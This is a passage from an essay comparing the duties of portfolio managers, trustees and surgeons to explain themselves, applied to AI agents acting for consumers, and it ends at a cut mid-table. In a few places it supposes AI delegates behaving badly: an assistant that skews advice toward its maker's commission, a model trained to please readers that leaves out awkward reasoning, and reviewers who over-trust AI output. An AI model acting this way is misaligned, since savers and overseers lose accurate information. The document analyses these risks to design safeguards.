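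A copy of the rule survived in the FCA's rulebook for a group of firms, mostly advisers and intermediaries, that are exempt from the main regime. The FCA's *The MiFID Organisational Regulation* (2025), or PS25/13, removed it from 23 October 2025. The paper describes the Treasury's earlier changes as a way to reduce the regulatory burden while keeping an appropriate degree of protection. The FCA's consultation received three responses, two of which commented on the notice and supported removing it. The paper names two respondents, both trade bodies, the Investment Association and the Lloyd's Market Association.

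None of these documents reports how clients behaved after receiving a notice. International Adviser's *PIMFA welcomes FCA consultation on permanent change to 10% rule* reports that the FCA said in 2021 that the relaxed rules gave it a chance to consider how effective the notices were. Firms could have run a fairly good test of whether the notices caused panic by comparing how many clients sold after a 9.9% fall with how many sold after a 10.1% fall. The two groups had almost the same experience, but only the second was due a notice. Without such a comparison, panic selling is a plausible theory put forward largely by firms that also stood to save on paperwork, and the evidence that the notices helped anyone is no stronger.

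A more basic problem is that a 10% fall is weak evidence of how the manager has behaved. A careful manager who follows the mandate exactly will still have to send notices in a market crash, while one who buys prohibited investments in a rising market may never have to. A client deciding whether to keep the arrangement would find notice of a breach of the mandate or a change of strategy more useful. But a fixed percentage doesn't depend on the manager's judgement. If the rule required notice of anything material, managers might persuade themselves that their own losses were immaterial. A sensible rule for AI delegates might keep a fixed trigger but also require the notice to state whether the delegate had stayed within its mandate.

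The EU came close to dropping the rule as well. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed a package of reforms called the Retail Investment Strategy. In *EU reaches political agreement on the Retail Investment Strategy* (2025), Luxembourg's bankers' association (ABBL) welcomed the removal of the 10% notice as a way to prevent panic selling. The package consisted of a directive amending MiFID II and a separate regulation on product information. In November 2026, Parliament adopted the regulation but voted down the directive, as Mulder reported in *EU Friday* (2026). The fund industry had lobbied against the directive's requirement for managers to prove that their products offer value for money, so the 10% notice appears to remain in EU law because of a dispute unrelated to it.

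The Commission may yet revisit the loss notice, since Article 25 empowers it to set the content of client reports through delegated rules. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, also plans to streamline disclosures and reduce information overload, and to test the changes with consumers. Testing the loss notice this way would at least show whether clients understand it, although people may act differently in a test than when they are losing their own money.

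### The American approach

US federal law applies one broad fiduciary duty to investment advisers, whether they recommend investments for the client to approve (in a non-discretionary account) or trade without approval (in a discretionary one). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US securities industry, published an interpretation of this duty in 2019. Advisers must act in the client's best interest and fully disclose the material facts about the relationship, including conflicts of interest. The parties can shape the duty by agreement but can't waive it altogether.

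How much the duty requires depends on what the adviser has agreed to do. According to the SEC, an adviser who sells a one-off financial plan is unlikely to have to monitor the client's investments afterwards, while one who charges a continuing fee to manage a portfolio usually must. The SEC's interpretation doesn't require anything like MiFID's written statement of suitability before each recommended trade. Under American law, an adviser with more discretion therefore tends to owe the client more continuing care, but not necessarily more explanation.

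Even an adviser with full discretion needs a client's consent to sell the client an investment from the adviser's own holdings. Section 206(3) of the Investment Advisers Act requires the adviser to disclose this role in writing and get consent before completing the transaction, whatever its size. Congress singled out trades in which the adviser is on the other side of the deal, and an AI delegate could likewise ask before it buys anything from its own provider.

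### From portfolio managers to AI agents

The FCA's board commissioned the Mills Review, published in July 2026, to consider how AI could change financial services for ordinary consumers. Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, so for most people an AI agent wouldn't replace an adviser who gives them written reasons.

Mills expects firms and consumers to move from AI that recommends to AI that acts, with consumers consenting by setting limits in advance instead of approving each step. He wants these mandates to be bounded and revocable, and the agent's actions to be traceable. Such a mandate is much like the agreement a portfolio manager's client signs. But a portfolio manager might make forty trades a year for a client, whereas an AI agent that looks after someone's bills, savings and credit cards could make thousands of small decisions. Mills doubts that consenting once,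 at the start, covers them all.

Returning to an explanation before every decision would not solve this. If an agent made a thousand decisions a year and the saver spent two minutes reading each explanation, that would take more than 33 hours. MiFID's rules suggest a middle course. A firm that periodically assesses suitability must do so at least once a year, and more often for riskier clients or products. An AI agent could send the saver a short statement every few months of the goals it has inferred, and ask whether they are still right. It would need a reply, since many people never open their quarterly statements.

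The agent might also have less excuse for misjudging the saver's circumstances. Under the detailed MiFID rules, a firm may rely on what clients have told it unless it knows or ought to know that the information is plainly out of date or incomplete. A firm that sends out a questionnaire once a year could easily miss the roof. Mills points out that AI agents may draw on more information about consumers than firms have used before. If the saver's assistant can read their emails, and one contains a roofer's quote for £12,000, the firm could hardly say that it had no reason to doubt the questionnaire.

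Mills would be stricter in one respect than the rules on portfolio managers, which let a manager make the largest trade of the year without asking the client, provided it is suitable and within the mandate. He expects firms to automate routine, easily reversed tasks more freely and to put stronger controls on actions that are high-value or important to the customer. He also warns that human approval is not a simple safeguard, because reviewers may be overloaded, lack the right information or trust the AI too readily.

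In Mills's consumer survey, demand for AI that makes decisions was strongest where the choices felt complex or important, particularly in debt advice, pensions and investments. This could make his approach awkward in practice, because these are the decisions for which it would most often require the agent to stop and ask. The answers are only a rough guide, since most respondents have probably never used such a service. People who want help with a pension may also be happy to approve the final step.

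The survey also found that around 26% of adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, though few realise that the formal routes to compensation won't apply. Such a tool will explain why it suggested one fund over another, perhaps at greater length than an adviser would, but there may be no regulated firm responsible for whether the suggestion suits the person asking. Mills recommends that the FCA secure and adapt the boundary of what it regulates. Until it does, a saver who gets a full explanation from a chatbot could still be less protected than the client of a portfolio manager who explains very little.

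For regulated firms, a language model's advice can be harder to explain than that of earlier automated services, known as robo-advisers. Robo-advisers typically use fixed rules to match a client's answers to one of a few standard portfolios, so a firm can say exactly why two clients got different results. A language model, however, may answer two similar questions differently. Mills notes that a firm may have to justify such differences, and that a useful answer is not enough "if the basis for it cannot be reconstructed".

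Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026) summarises a paper by Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross that compares how language models and robo-advisers meet the duties of care and loyalty. Lo and Ross propose research on how to build fiduciary standards into AI systems, including through compliance modules and rules that regulators help to design. A module that checked each proposed trade against the mandate, the client's circumstances and the cost of switching could produce much of the evidence that Article 54 requires. The firm could then show that a trade was suitable without relying on the language model's own explanation of its choice.

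## Trustees who may decide without giving reasons

A portfolio manager has to explain every few months how the investments suit the client. Some English trustees have much wider discretion but never have to give reasons for their decisions. They are the best counterexample to the idea that a delegate with more discretion owes more explanation.

In a trust, someone (the settlor) hands property to trustees, who must use it for the benefit of other people (the beneficiaries). If the trust is discretionary, the trustees also choose which beneficiaries receive money, how much and when. A grandmother might leave £500,000 on these terms because she can't know which of her four grandchildren will fall ill or lose a job. The settlor writes the mandate. The beneficiaries are the principals in that the trustees work for them, but they can't give the trustees orders.

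In the High Court of Justice's *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor* (2008), Mr Justice Briggs traced trustees' protection from having to give reasons to an 1851 dispute over a charity. In that dispute, the Lord Chancellor held that courts should examine whether trustees had deliberated honestly and fairly, but should generally not review whether their conclusion was correct. If trustees gave a reason that did not justify their decision, however, a court could correct the decision. The Lord Chancellor therefore thought trustees would often be prudent to say only that they had met, considered the matter and reached a conclusion.

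### The Londonderry family

The leading authority is the Court of Appeal's *Londonderry, Re* (1964), which lawyers usually call Re Londonderry's Settlement (1965). In 1934 the Seventh Marquess of Londonderry had put colliery shares into a trust for his descendants. By the 1960s the trust had 22 possible beneficiaries, and the trustees had decided to distribute the remaining capital among some of them. Lady Helen Walsh, one of the Marquess's children, thought her share was too small. She asked for the accounts, the records of the distributions, the minutes of the trustees' meetings and their correspondence. The trustees handed over the accounts and the records of the distributions, and asked the court whether they had to provide the rest.

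Lady Helen argued that documents the trustees held for the trust belonged to the beneficiaries. The first judge felt bound to agree, but the appeal judges did not. Lord Justice Harman pointed out that the minutes would reveal the motives and reasons that trustees were entitled to keep to themselves. To keep that right, trustees would have to write nothing down or destroy their papers after each meeting. Lord Justice Salmon thought it contrary to common sense to protect a reason only until somebody wrote it down.

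The court's order let the trustees withhold their agendas, their letters to one another and to beneficiaries, and any document that disclosed their deliberations or the material behind them. They still had to disclose legal advice about how they were entitled to use their powers. The trustees had themselves accepted in their notice of appeal that Lady Helen could see minutes and solicitors' letters as far as these concerned the management of the property. They wanted to keep private how they had chosen between members of the family. The savings assistant's choice of account is much closer to managing property, so this case gives little support for keeping the assistant's reasons from the saver.

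### Who controls the documents

The idea that beneficiaries own trust documents was hard to apply to discretionary trusts, because someone who may never receive anything doesn't clearly own anything. Maitland Chambers' *Vadim Schmidt v Rosewood Trust Ltd (2003)* describes an Isle of Man dispute in which the courts had to address this problem. Schmidt's father had helped to set up two trusts that apparently received more than $105 million, and then died unexpectedly without a will. Schmidt wanted the accounts and information about the assets, but his opponents argued that someone who was only a possible beneficiary had no property right in such documents.

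The Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, rejected that test. It held that courts can order disclosure because they supervise trusts, regardless of who owns the papers. By the same reasoning, no beneficiary has an automatic right to see a trust document. A court has to weigh the interests of the beneficiaries, the trustees and outsiders, and it may black out passages or restrict how people use what they read.

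Five years later, Basil Dunning's children tested how much of the Londonderry rule remained. In 1995 Dunning set up a discretionary trust of farmland and other property and wrote the trustees a letter of wishes, a non-binding note on how he would like them to use their discretion. His children learned of the trust only in 2005, more than two years after his death. The trustees refused to show them the letter, saying that disclosure would cause family discord, and three of the children sued.

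Briggs held that the Londonderry rule was still good law and that it covered letters of wishes in family trusts. Trustees may keep such a letter confidential or disclose it, as they judge best for the beneficiaries, and they need not give reasons for a refusal. He still ordered disclosure to the children, because the trustees planned to ask a court to approve the final distribution and would then have to explain themselves fully. Briggs saw no sense in paying for the same argument twice. He said he would otherwise have upheld the refusal, and he gave the trustees a chance to reconsider their plan.

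Briggs had also read the letter in private to test whether the trustees' fear of discord was rational. He could do so because they had mentioned that fear, and a court may examine any reasons that trustees volunteer. Trustees who explain themselves are therefore easier to challenge than those who stay silent. Copying this into the rules for AI delegates would be unwise, because a company whose assistant explained every transfer could face claims over its bad explanations, while a competitor whose product explained nothing would be safer.

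Moffett's *Trustees' duties revisited* reports that English courts have since qualified both the Londonderry and Schmidt principles in Lewis v Tamplin. Moffett concludes that not all beneficiaries or trustee decisions are equal.

### What the trustees still owe

Trustees who keep their reasons private must still account for the money. Lady Helen received the accounts without a court order. vLex's *Beneficiaries' Rights To The Disclosure of Trust Documents* explains that English law treats the duty to account as part of an "irreducible core" of obligations, without which there is no trust.

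Trustees also owe a duty of loyalty, which courts can often enforce without knowing anyone's reasons. Dunning's children brought a second claim, under the rule against self-dealing, about his partner Patricia, whom he later married. Moments after becoming a trustee, she had taken part in signing documents that made her a beneficiary and gave her the trust's income after Dunning's death. Lawyers on both sides told the court that the letter of wishes was most unlikely to affect this claim. Similarly, a record of the commission an AI provider earned on each account would reveal a conflict of interest even if nobody could reconstruct why the assistant chose that account.

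Trustees must also think their decisions through. In Pitt v Holt (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that judges can set a decision aside for "inadequate deliberation", meaning a failure to consider something relevant, but only if the failure was serious enough to be a breach of duty. Trustees who act on reputable professional advice are usually not in breach. Even when the court finds a breach, it may decide not to undo the decision.

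Such a claim can be very hard to win, as the Privy Council's *Ashley Dawson-Damer (Appellant) v Grampian Trust Company Ltd and another (Respondents) (Bahamas)* (2025) illustrates. Dawson-Damer was a beneficiary of a family trust in the Bahamas, where the relevant law is the same as in England. In 2006 and 2009 the trustee company moved about 98% of the assets, worth $402 million, into new trusts that excluded her. She found out in November 2013, sued in 2015, went through a 21-day trial and received a final decision in July 2025.

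The judges agreed with her that the trustee had breached its duty. It had no up-to-date information about her finances and had relied on people known to be hostile to her, who were relying on newspaper reports. She still lost, because the judges concluded that she couldn't show that a proper inquiry even might have changed the decision. She was already very wealthy, the settlor had intended the trust mainly for the next generation, and the trustee had left 2% of the assets in the old trust as a safety net for her. Wilberforce Chambers notes that the ruling is not strictly binding on UK courts.

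An AI delegate could make the duty to deliberate easier to enforce, because a log can record which facts the system retrieved before it acted and how old those facts were. If the savings assistant had locked up the £20,000 without opening anything newer than last year's questionnaire, an auditor could discover this in minutes. The log wouldn't show how the model interpreted the facts it retrieved. But the Bahamian trustee breached its duty by failing to get information, and a log is good evidence of that kind of failure.

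Finally, a court can review what trustees have done. A beneficiary who sues them for bad faith can obtain the relevant documents in the lawsuit, including those that reveal reasons, but it is hard to find grounds for the accusation without seeing the documents first. Judges can reduce this problem by reading the papers privately, as Briggs did and as the Arizona Court of Appeals (2011) approved in a dispute over a trustee with "sole discretion". In New Zealand, the Supreme Court requires judges to decide independently what beneficiaries should see, not just whether the trustee's refusal was defensible, according to Mondaq's *the final word on disclosure of trust information to beneficiaries*. An ombudsman could play a similar role for AI delegates, and read reasons that would be useless or harmful to give to the person complaining.

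### The American duty to inform

The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that American states adopt with their own changes, gives beneficiaries much more information. Under §813, as reproduced by the Kansas Judicial Council, trustees must keep the main beneficiaries reasonably informed about how they are running the trust and about the material facts the beneficiaries need to protect their interests. A trustee must tell these beneficiaries about an irrevocable trust within 60 days of learning that it exists, and give them a copy of its terms on request. Those who may currently receive money get a report at least once a year listing the trust's assets, receipts and payments, and the trustee's fees. Trustees must also promptly answer reasonable requests for information.

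These rules would have made a large difference in the English and Bahamian disputes. Dunning's children would probably have heard about the trust within months rather than after ten years. Dawson-Damer would have received a report showing that 60% of the assets had gone in 2006, well before the second transfer.

The drafters say that the annual report is usually enough, but that a trustee may have to give advance notice before selling land, a stake in a family business or anything else that is hard to value or replace. They make an exception if the notice would do serious harm, for instance by scaring off the only serious buyer. This rule is more sensible than one that requires notice at a fixed percentage loss, because beneficiaries hear in advance about decisions they could not easily reverse.

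Like the agent's duty to inform, §813 mainly concerns facts. A trustee who reports a payment of $50,000 to one grandchild does not usually have to say why the others got nothing. The American and English rules therefore differ less on whether trustees must give reasons than on what other information they must disclose. The American code also limits the discretion itself, since §814 requires a trustee to act in good faith and in the beneficiaries' interests even if the settlor has called the discretion "absolute" or "uncontrolled".

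Beneficiaries can waive their reports and later change their minds. The trustee remains liable for anything the missing reports would have revealed.

States differ on whether the settlor can remove the duty altogether. The Vermont General Assembly's *Duty to inform and report* keeps the model law's wording of the general duty, while the Utah Legislature's *Duty to inform and report* (2025) applies it only if the trust's terms don't say otherwise. Utah's approach is reasonable for settlors because they are giving away their own property, but it would be a bad model for AI services, where the provider writes the terms for handling somebody else's money.

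### Whether the case for silence fits AI

The English judges justified the trustees' protection on several grounds, and hardly any of them fit an assistant that works for one person.

Confidentiality is the strongest reason for letting trustees withhold their reasons. Briggs gave the example of trustees who need to find out whether a beneficiary has a life-threatening illness, but who should not be the ones to tell the beneficiary about it. An AI system that divided a company's hardship fund among its employees might hold similar information, and it shouldn't tell one applicant that a colleague's cancer was the reason for a smaller grant. The saver's assistant has no such secrets to keep, because the information about the roof belongs to the saver. Even the system running the hardship fund could explain its general criteria without mentioning the colleague's diagnosis.

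Salmon thought nothing was more likely to embitter a family than making trustees state their reasons. This argument also applies only when several people have competing claims. Silence doesn't obviously keep the peace, since the Londonderrys, the Dunnings and the Dawson-Damers all ended up in court. These cases are weak evidence, because families who never quarrelled over their trustees' silence don't appear in law reports, but the judges offered no evidence beyond their own experience.

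Another argument is that trustees must be able to deliberate frankly. In a judgment that Briggs quoted, Jersey's Royal Court observed that trustees may have to discuss a beneficiary's weaknesses of character, and would hold back if the beneficiary could read the discussion. Software isn't embarrassed by what it writes about its user, but developers could create a similar problem by rewarding a model for reasoning that readers like, since the model might then leave out awkward considerations. Developers would need to change what they reward, because hiding the reasoning from users would not be enough if training still rewarded the model for pleasing readers.

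The judges also wanted to prevent litigation and feared that nobody would accept an "arduous unpaid office" if disappointed relatives could question every decision. Companies that sell AI services are paid and can buy insurance, but they could fairly complain if each explanation could start an argument over £100 of interest. The law could address this by requiring the assistant to give its reasons while letting users sue only over breaches of the mandate, disloyalty and serious carelessness.

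Critics have long objected that withholding reasons undermines the duties that trustees do owe. Underhill and Hayton, a leading textbook on trusts, argues that beneficiaries can't tell whether trustees have ignored the settlor's purposes unless they can find out what those purposes were. Briggs replied that trustees answer to beneficiaries for their honesty and fairness, not for the correctness of their decisions. This reply is only partly convincing, because a serious failure to consider relevant matters is also a breach, and beneficiaries need some information to detect it.

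### Advice that nobody can check

Economists have a different argument for delegating without asking for reasons: the reasons may be worth very little. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) analyses an expert who knows the right decision but would prefer a slightly different one.

Suppose the saver wants to put the £20,000 in a fixed-term account. The right term depends on when the roofer will need paying, and is equally likely to be anything from zero to one year. Only the assistant knows the right term. The saver's loss is the square of the error in years, so one large mistake is worse than several small ones. The assistant's maker earns more commission on longer terms, so the assistant prefers a term that is *b* years longer than the right one. If *b* is 0.1, that is about five weeks too long.

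If the saver hands over the decision, the error is always *b* and the loss is *b*², or 0.010. The saver could instead ask for advice and then decide. The saver knows about the commission, so if the assistant recommends seven months, the saver will subtract five weeks. An assistant that accounts for this will recommend a longer term, the saver will subtract more, and in the end the saver can't trust any precise figure.

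Vague advice can still be credible. At *b* = 0.1, the assistant can usefully say only "short" or "long", with the dividing line at 0.3 years. A saver who hears "short" chooses 0.15 years, the middle of that range, and one who hears "long" chooses 0.65. When the right term is exactly 0.3, the assistant would like 0.4, which is equally far from both choices, so it gains nothing by misreporting. More generally, the largest number of distinct messages, *N*, is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. The expected loss is then:

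Loss with advice = 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3

With two messages and *b* = 0.1, the loss is 0.031, about three times the loss from handing over the decision. The typical error is about nine weeks, compared with five when the decision is handed over.

Wouter Dessein (2002) compared the two arrangements in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* and found that delegation is better unless the expert's interests differ too much from the principal's. In this example, delegation is better whenever advice conveys any information, because the second term of the formula is then at least *b*². Keeping the decision is better only when *b* is above about 0.29. At *b* = 0.3, for instance, the assistant can't credibly say anything, so the saver does best to ignore it and choose six months, with an expected loss of 0.083, slightly less than the 0.090 from delegating.

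| Assistant's bias, *b* | Loss if the saver delegates | Loss if the saver asks for advice | Loss if the saver delegates with a maximum term of 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |

The last column shows the same model with a simple mandate. Even at *b* = 0.3, an assistant that may choose any term up to 0.7 years does less damage than a saver who decides alone, so a good limit can be more useful than an explanation.

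These results depend heavily on the assumption that the saver can't check the advice. If the assistant shows the saver the roofer's quote with the payment date on it, the saver can work out the right term and choose it, whatever commission the assistant's maker earns. The saver then loses only the time this takes. So the model supports omitting explanations that the principal has to take on trust, but not evidence that the principal can check.

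The saver in the model also knows the size of *b*, whereas most people don't know what an AI provider earns from its recommendations. They would need to be told about conflicts of interest even if they never asked for reasons. The expert in the model also exaggerates deliberately. An assistant that always added five weeks, without anticipating the saver's response, would be easy to correct.

Dessein also found that a principal who keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is a warning about version (b) of the savings assistant, which asks for approval. The saver's right to refuse may be less useful than it seems if they can't evaluate the proposal. Including the roofer's quote with the proposal lets them use that right well.

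### Watching actions or watching results

Even accurate information about a delegate can make the delegate perform worse. Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) studies delegates who want to appear competent, and distinguishes between observing their actions and observing the results. For example, a fund manager's research might suggest selling a popular share that able managers usually buy. If clients see only the trades, selling makes the manager look incompetent, so the manager may ignore the research and buy. If clients see only the returns, the manager looks best by making the most profitable choice.

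The pressure to conform arises only under certain conditions, chiefly when the expected choice is the one able delegates make more often. It harms the principal because decisions get worse and because good and bad delegates behave alike, which makes them harder to tell apart. The pressure can be weaker when the principal sees the results as well as the actions.

A provider of savings assistants could be under similar pressure. Suppose a little-known bank is as safe as a famous one and pays a better rate. The provider has an incentive to design the assistant to choose the famous bank if customers judge it by the names on their statements, but to find the better rate if they judge it by the interest they earn after fees and penalties.

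However, results are a poor guide when they take years to appear or depend mostly on luck, and they come too late for decisions that are hard to reverse. A saver who looked only at the interest would discover the withdrawal penalty only when they needed the money to pay the roofer. The provider could report results routinely, give notice before locking up the money, and keep a full log of actions for an auditor to check if something went wrong. The saver would then have less reason to judge the assistant on how conventional each step looked, and the auditor could still find out whether the assistant had broken its mandate.

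## Surgeons and informed consent

Trustees can often keep their reasons private, but a surgeon has to explain a great deal, nearly all of it before the operation. In the consulting room the surgeon is an advisor, and the patient can refuse. Once the anaesthetic takes effect, the surgeon becomes a delegate, acting for a patient who can't answer questions or give new instructions. The law of informed consent governs this change of role. The savings assistant goes through a similar change when the saver first lets it move money on its own.

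### What the patient must hear first

For much of the twentieth century, courts mostly let the medical profession decide what patients should be told. A US federal court rejected that approach in Canterbury v Spence (1972). Jerry Canterbury had an operation for back pain at 19. His surgeon put the risk of paralysis at about 1% but didn't mention it, partly because he thought such warnings could put patients off surgery they needed. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. The court held that doctors must disclose what the patient needs to know to make a decision, whatever other doctors usually say. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it when deciding. Roughly half of American states still use the older professional standard.

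The UK's highest court reached a similar position 43 years later in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (Lords Kerr and Reed, 2015). Nadine Montgomery was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to produce babies with large shoulders. The agreed risk that the shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth was 9–10%. Her obstetrician never mentioned this, although Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The obstetrician was thinking of the much smaller risks of serious harm when the shoulders stick, which the judgment puts at about 0.2% for damage to the nerves of the arm and less than 0.1% for cerebral palsy or death from a trapped umbilical cord. The obstetrician also believed that if she warned patients, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she thought was not in mothers' interests.

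The baby's shoulders did stick. The staff took 12 minutes to free him, and the lack of oxygen caused cerebral palsy. A planned caesarean would have avoided the injury.

Montgomery won, and the court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. The judges warned against reducing materiality to percentages, since a patient may also care about how the harm would affect her life and how the alternatives compare. The obstetrician had withheld the information because she expected it to change her patient's decision, but that was a strong reason to disclose it. Likewise, if a bank finds that customers turn down an account once they hear about its withdrawal penalty, it can't reasonably call the penalty immaterial.

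A risk can also be material because of something the doctor knows, or should know, about the particular patient. In the Australian case of Rogers v Whitaker, an eye operation carried a risk of about one in 14,000 of blindness in the other eye. The patient was already blind in the eye being operated on, so she risked losing her sight completely. Similarly, the saver's roof makes the withdrawal penalty material, though many other customers could safely ignore it.

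### Who decides what counts as an alternative

A doctor can't describe every conceivable treatment. *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2023, concerned a man who had twice gone into hospital with chest pains. The cardiologist who saw him didn't discuss anti-inflammatory drugs with him because she did not think they were appropriate. He later died, and his family argued that she should have offered him the choice.

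They lost. The judges held that a doctor's professional judgment determines which alternatives are reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion would support that judgment. In their example, a doctor who considers ten possible treatments and rejects six must tell the patient about the remaining four, with their risks and benefits, but need not mention the six. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) emphasises that the doctor can't mention only the treatment he or she prefers.

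This rule is sensible for medicine, but it leaves a lot of power with whoever draws up the list. Version (b) of the savings assistant has the same power over which accounts the saver sees. Other cardiologists can judge whether a cardiologist's list was responsible, but no profession has agreed on how an AI system should choose savings accounts. The company could partly make up for this by stating the rule it used, such as "easy-access accounts paying over 4%". A saver who would accept a month's notice for a better rate could then ask for a different list.

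### What consent leaves out

Patients don't need an account of surgical technique. Kerr and Reed said that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information", or by routinely demanding a signature on a form. California's highest court had said in Cobbs v Grant (1972) that patients don't need a "mini-course in medical science". A surgeon removing a gallbladder should tell the patient that the operation might injure the bile duct, and that it might switch from keyhole to open surgery, but need not explain how to place the clips.

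Surgeons tell patients the considerations for and against an operation without explaining how they came to recommend it. Similarly, agents owe their principals facts, but usually not an account of how they weighed those facts.

Consent also doesn't excuse careless surgery. A surgeon who carelessly cuts the wrong duct is liable even if the patient knew of the risk. Likewise, companies that deploy AI shouldn't be able to use a warning that "the assistant may make mistakes" to excuse careless ones.

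### When the operation changes

In the Minnesota case Mohr v Williams (1905), Anna Mohr agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon examined her left ear, found it in worse condition and operated on it instead. He did the work skilfully, and her family doctor, who was in the room, did not object. The court still held that the surgeon had committed a battery, because she had not consented to an operation on her left ear. It added that a surgeon who discovers an unexpected danger to the patient's life or health may go beyond what the patient agreed to.

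Two Canadian cases show where that exception ends. In Marshall v Curry (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia found a diseased testicle and removed it because he thought it threatened the patient's life. The court held that he was justified because waiting would have been unreasonable. In Murray v McMurchy (1949), a surgeon performing a caesarean section found fibroid tumours and tied the patient's fallopian tubes to spare her the dangers of another pregnancy. She won her case because another pregnancy was not an immediate danger, so the surgeon could have let her wake up and decide.

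A North Carolina court gave surgeons more latitude in Kennedy v Parrott (1956). It ruled that a surgeon removing an appendix could puncture ovarian cysts he found nearby, reasoning that patients having internal surgery generally expect the surgeon to deal with such problems. This is a reasonable guess about what many patients would want, since a second operation has its own risks, but the surgeon can often ask beforehand instead.

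On the NHS's standard consent form, the surgeon lists extra procedures that might become necessary, such as a blood transfusion, and the patient can name any that the surgeon must not carry out without further discussion. Beyond these, the patient agrees only to what is necessary to save life or prevent serious harm. The form is a good template for a mandate. The saver could allow the assistant to use the next-best account if the first one closes to new customers, but rule out any account with a penalty.

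After the operation, the surgeon's notes provide a record. Since 2014, healthcare organisations in England have also had to tell patients about serious safety incidents, give a truthful account of the known facts and apologise. Patients therefore get some explanation after surgery as well as before it, but they hear much less if the surgeon kept to the plan than if the operation went wrong.

### Patients who would rather not know

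Kerr and Reed said that doctors need not discuss risks with a patient who makes clear that they don't want to hear them. Doctors may also withhold a risk if they reasonably think that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, though the judges warned against abusing this exception to take the decision away from the patient.

The UK General Medical Council's 2008 guidance was stricter about how patients could decline information. It told doctors to find out why a patient didn't want to know, and still to provide basic facts such as the treatment's aim and what it would involve. If the patient refused even these, doctors had to explain that the consent might not be valid, record the refusal and make clear that the patient could ask again later.

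A patient who declines to hear the risks of an operation still has to know what the operation is. Similarly, a saver who declines to hear the details should still be told that the assistant can lock up the money for a year.

### Telling patients that AI was involved

In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Glenn Cohen imagines a man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends surgery and explains its risks in full. She doesn't mention that her recommendation rests on an AI system's analysis of his health record. Cohen concludes that American law would generally not hold her liable for leaving this out. Doctors also draw on textbooks, journals and half-remembered lectures without listing them for the patient. He sees a stronger case for disclosure if the patient asks, if the system is especially opaque, if it plays an unusually large role in the decision, or if its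 purpose is to cut costs.

Maximilian Kiener (2021) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and the Disclosure of Risks* that doctors should sometimes disclose the risks of AI, including cyberattacks, bias and assumptions that don't fit the patient. Joshua Hatherley disagrees in *Are Clinicians Ethically Obligated to Disclose Their Use of Medical Machine Learning Systems to Patients?* (2025). He finds the usual arguments for a general duty to disclose unconvincing, and he warns that hospitals could use disclosure to avoid responsibility for using a system badly. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, by Michelle Mello and colleagues (2025), takes a middle position, in which disclosure depends on how much harm an error could do and whether patients could act on the information.

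American states have started to require healthcare providers to disclose some uses of AI. Since January 2025, California has required providers to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Texas has no such general exemption. Since September 2025, practitioners there have had to disclose their use of AI in diagnosis, and a broader law in force since January 2026 covers AI used in health services or treatment. Except in emergencies, providers must tell patients by the day they receive the care.

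California's law ties disclosure to autonomy by requiring the label only when no professional has checked the message. That makes sense if the professional really reviews the message. But the Wharton experiments found that people often follow AI advice even when it's wrong, and a doctor who approves fifty messages in ten minutes has probably not reviewed them properly.

The case for disclosure is much stronger when the AI makes the decision. In Perna v Pirozzi (1983), New Jersey's highest court held that a patient who consents to an operation by one surgeon can sue for battery if another performs it without the patient's consent. By contrast, the NHS consent form states that there is no guarantee a particular person will operate. Patients can accept a substitute, but they have to know that substitution is possible. Someone who believes a doctor is renewing their prescription should similarly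 be told if software is doing it.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, the parties had signed in October 2025. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company, but patients can still sue if the system harms them.

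A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks a pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refer the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs. The permitted medicines still include some serious ones, such as the blood thinner apixaban.

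Before discussing a renewal, Doctronic must tell patients who it is, that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use and share their data, and where they can complain. Patients must also consent to take part. Throughout the conversation, the company must make clear that they can ask for a human doctor, which is the reasonable alternative in Montgomery's terms.

The required disclosures don't include the system's error rate or its reasons for approving a renewal. A patient who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for six years may not need a fresh explanation of the drug, because the original prescriber should have given one. The new risk is that the software will miss something a doctor would have noticed, and a reasonable patient might well want to know how often that happens. Doctronic has to log every decision point for review, but the agreement exempts the system from a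 rule requiring telehealth providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Reviewers could therefore learn more about a renewal than the patient does.

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three stages. A newer Utah pilot, in which Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments, follows the same pattern, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

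| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients: a doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it | 100 patients: a doctor approves each prescription |
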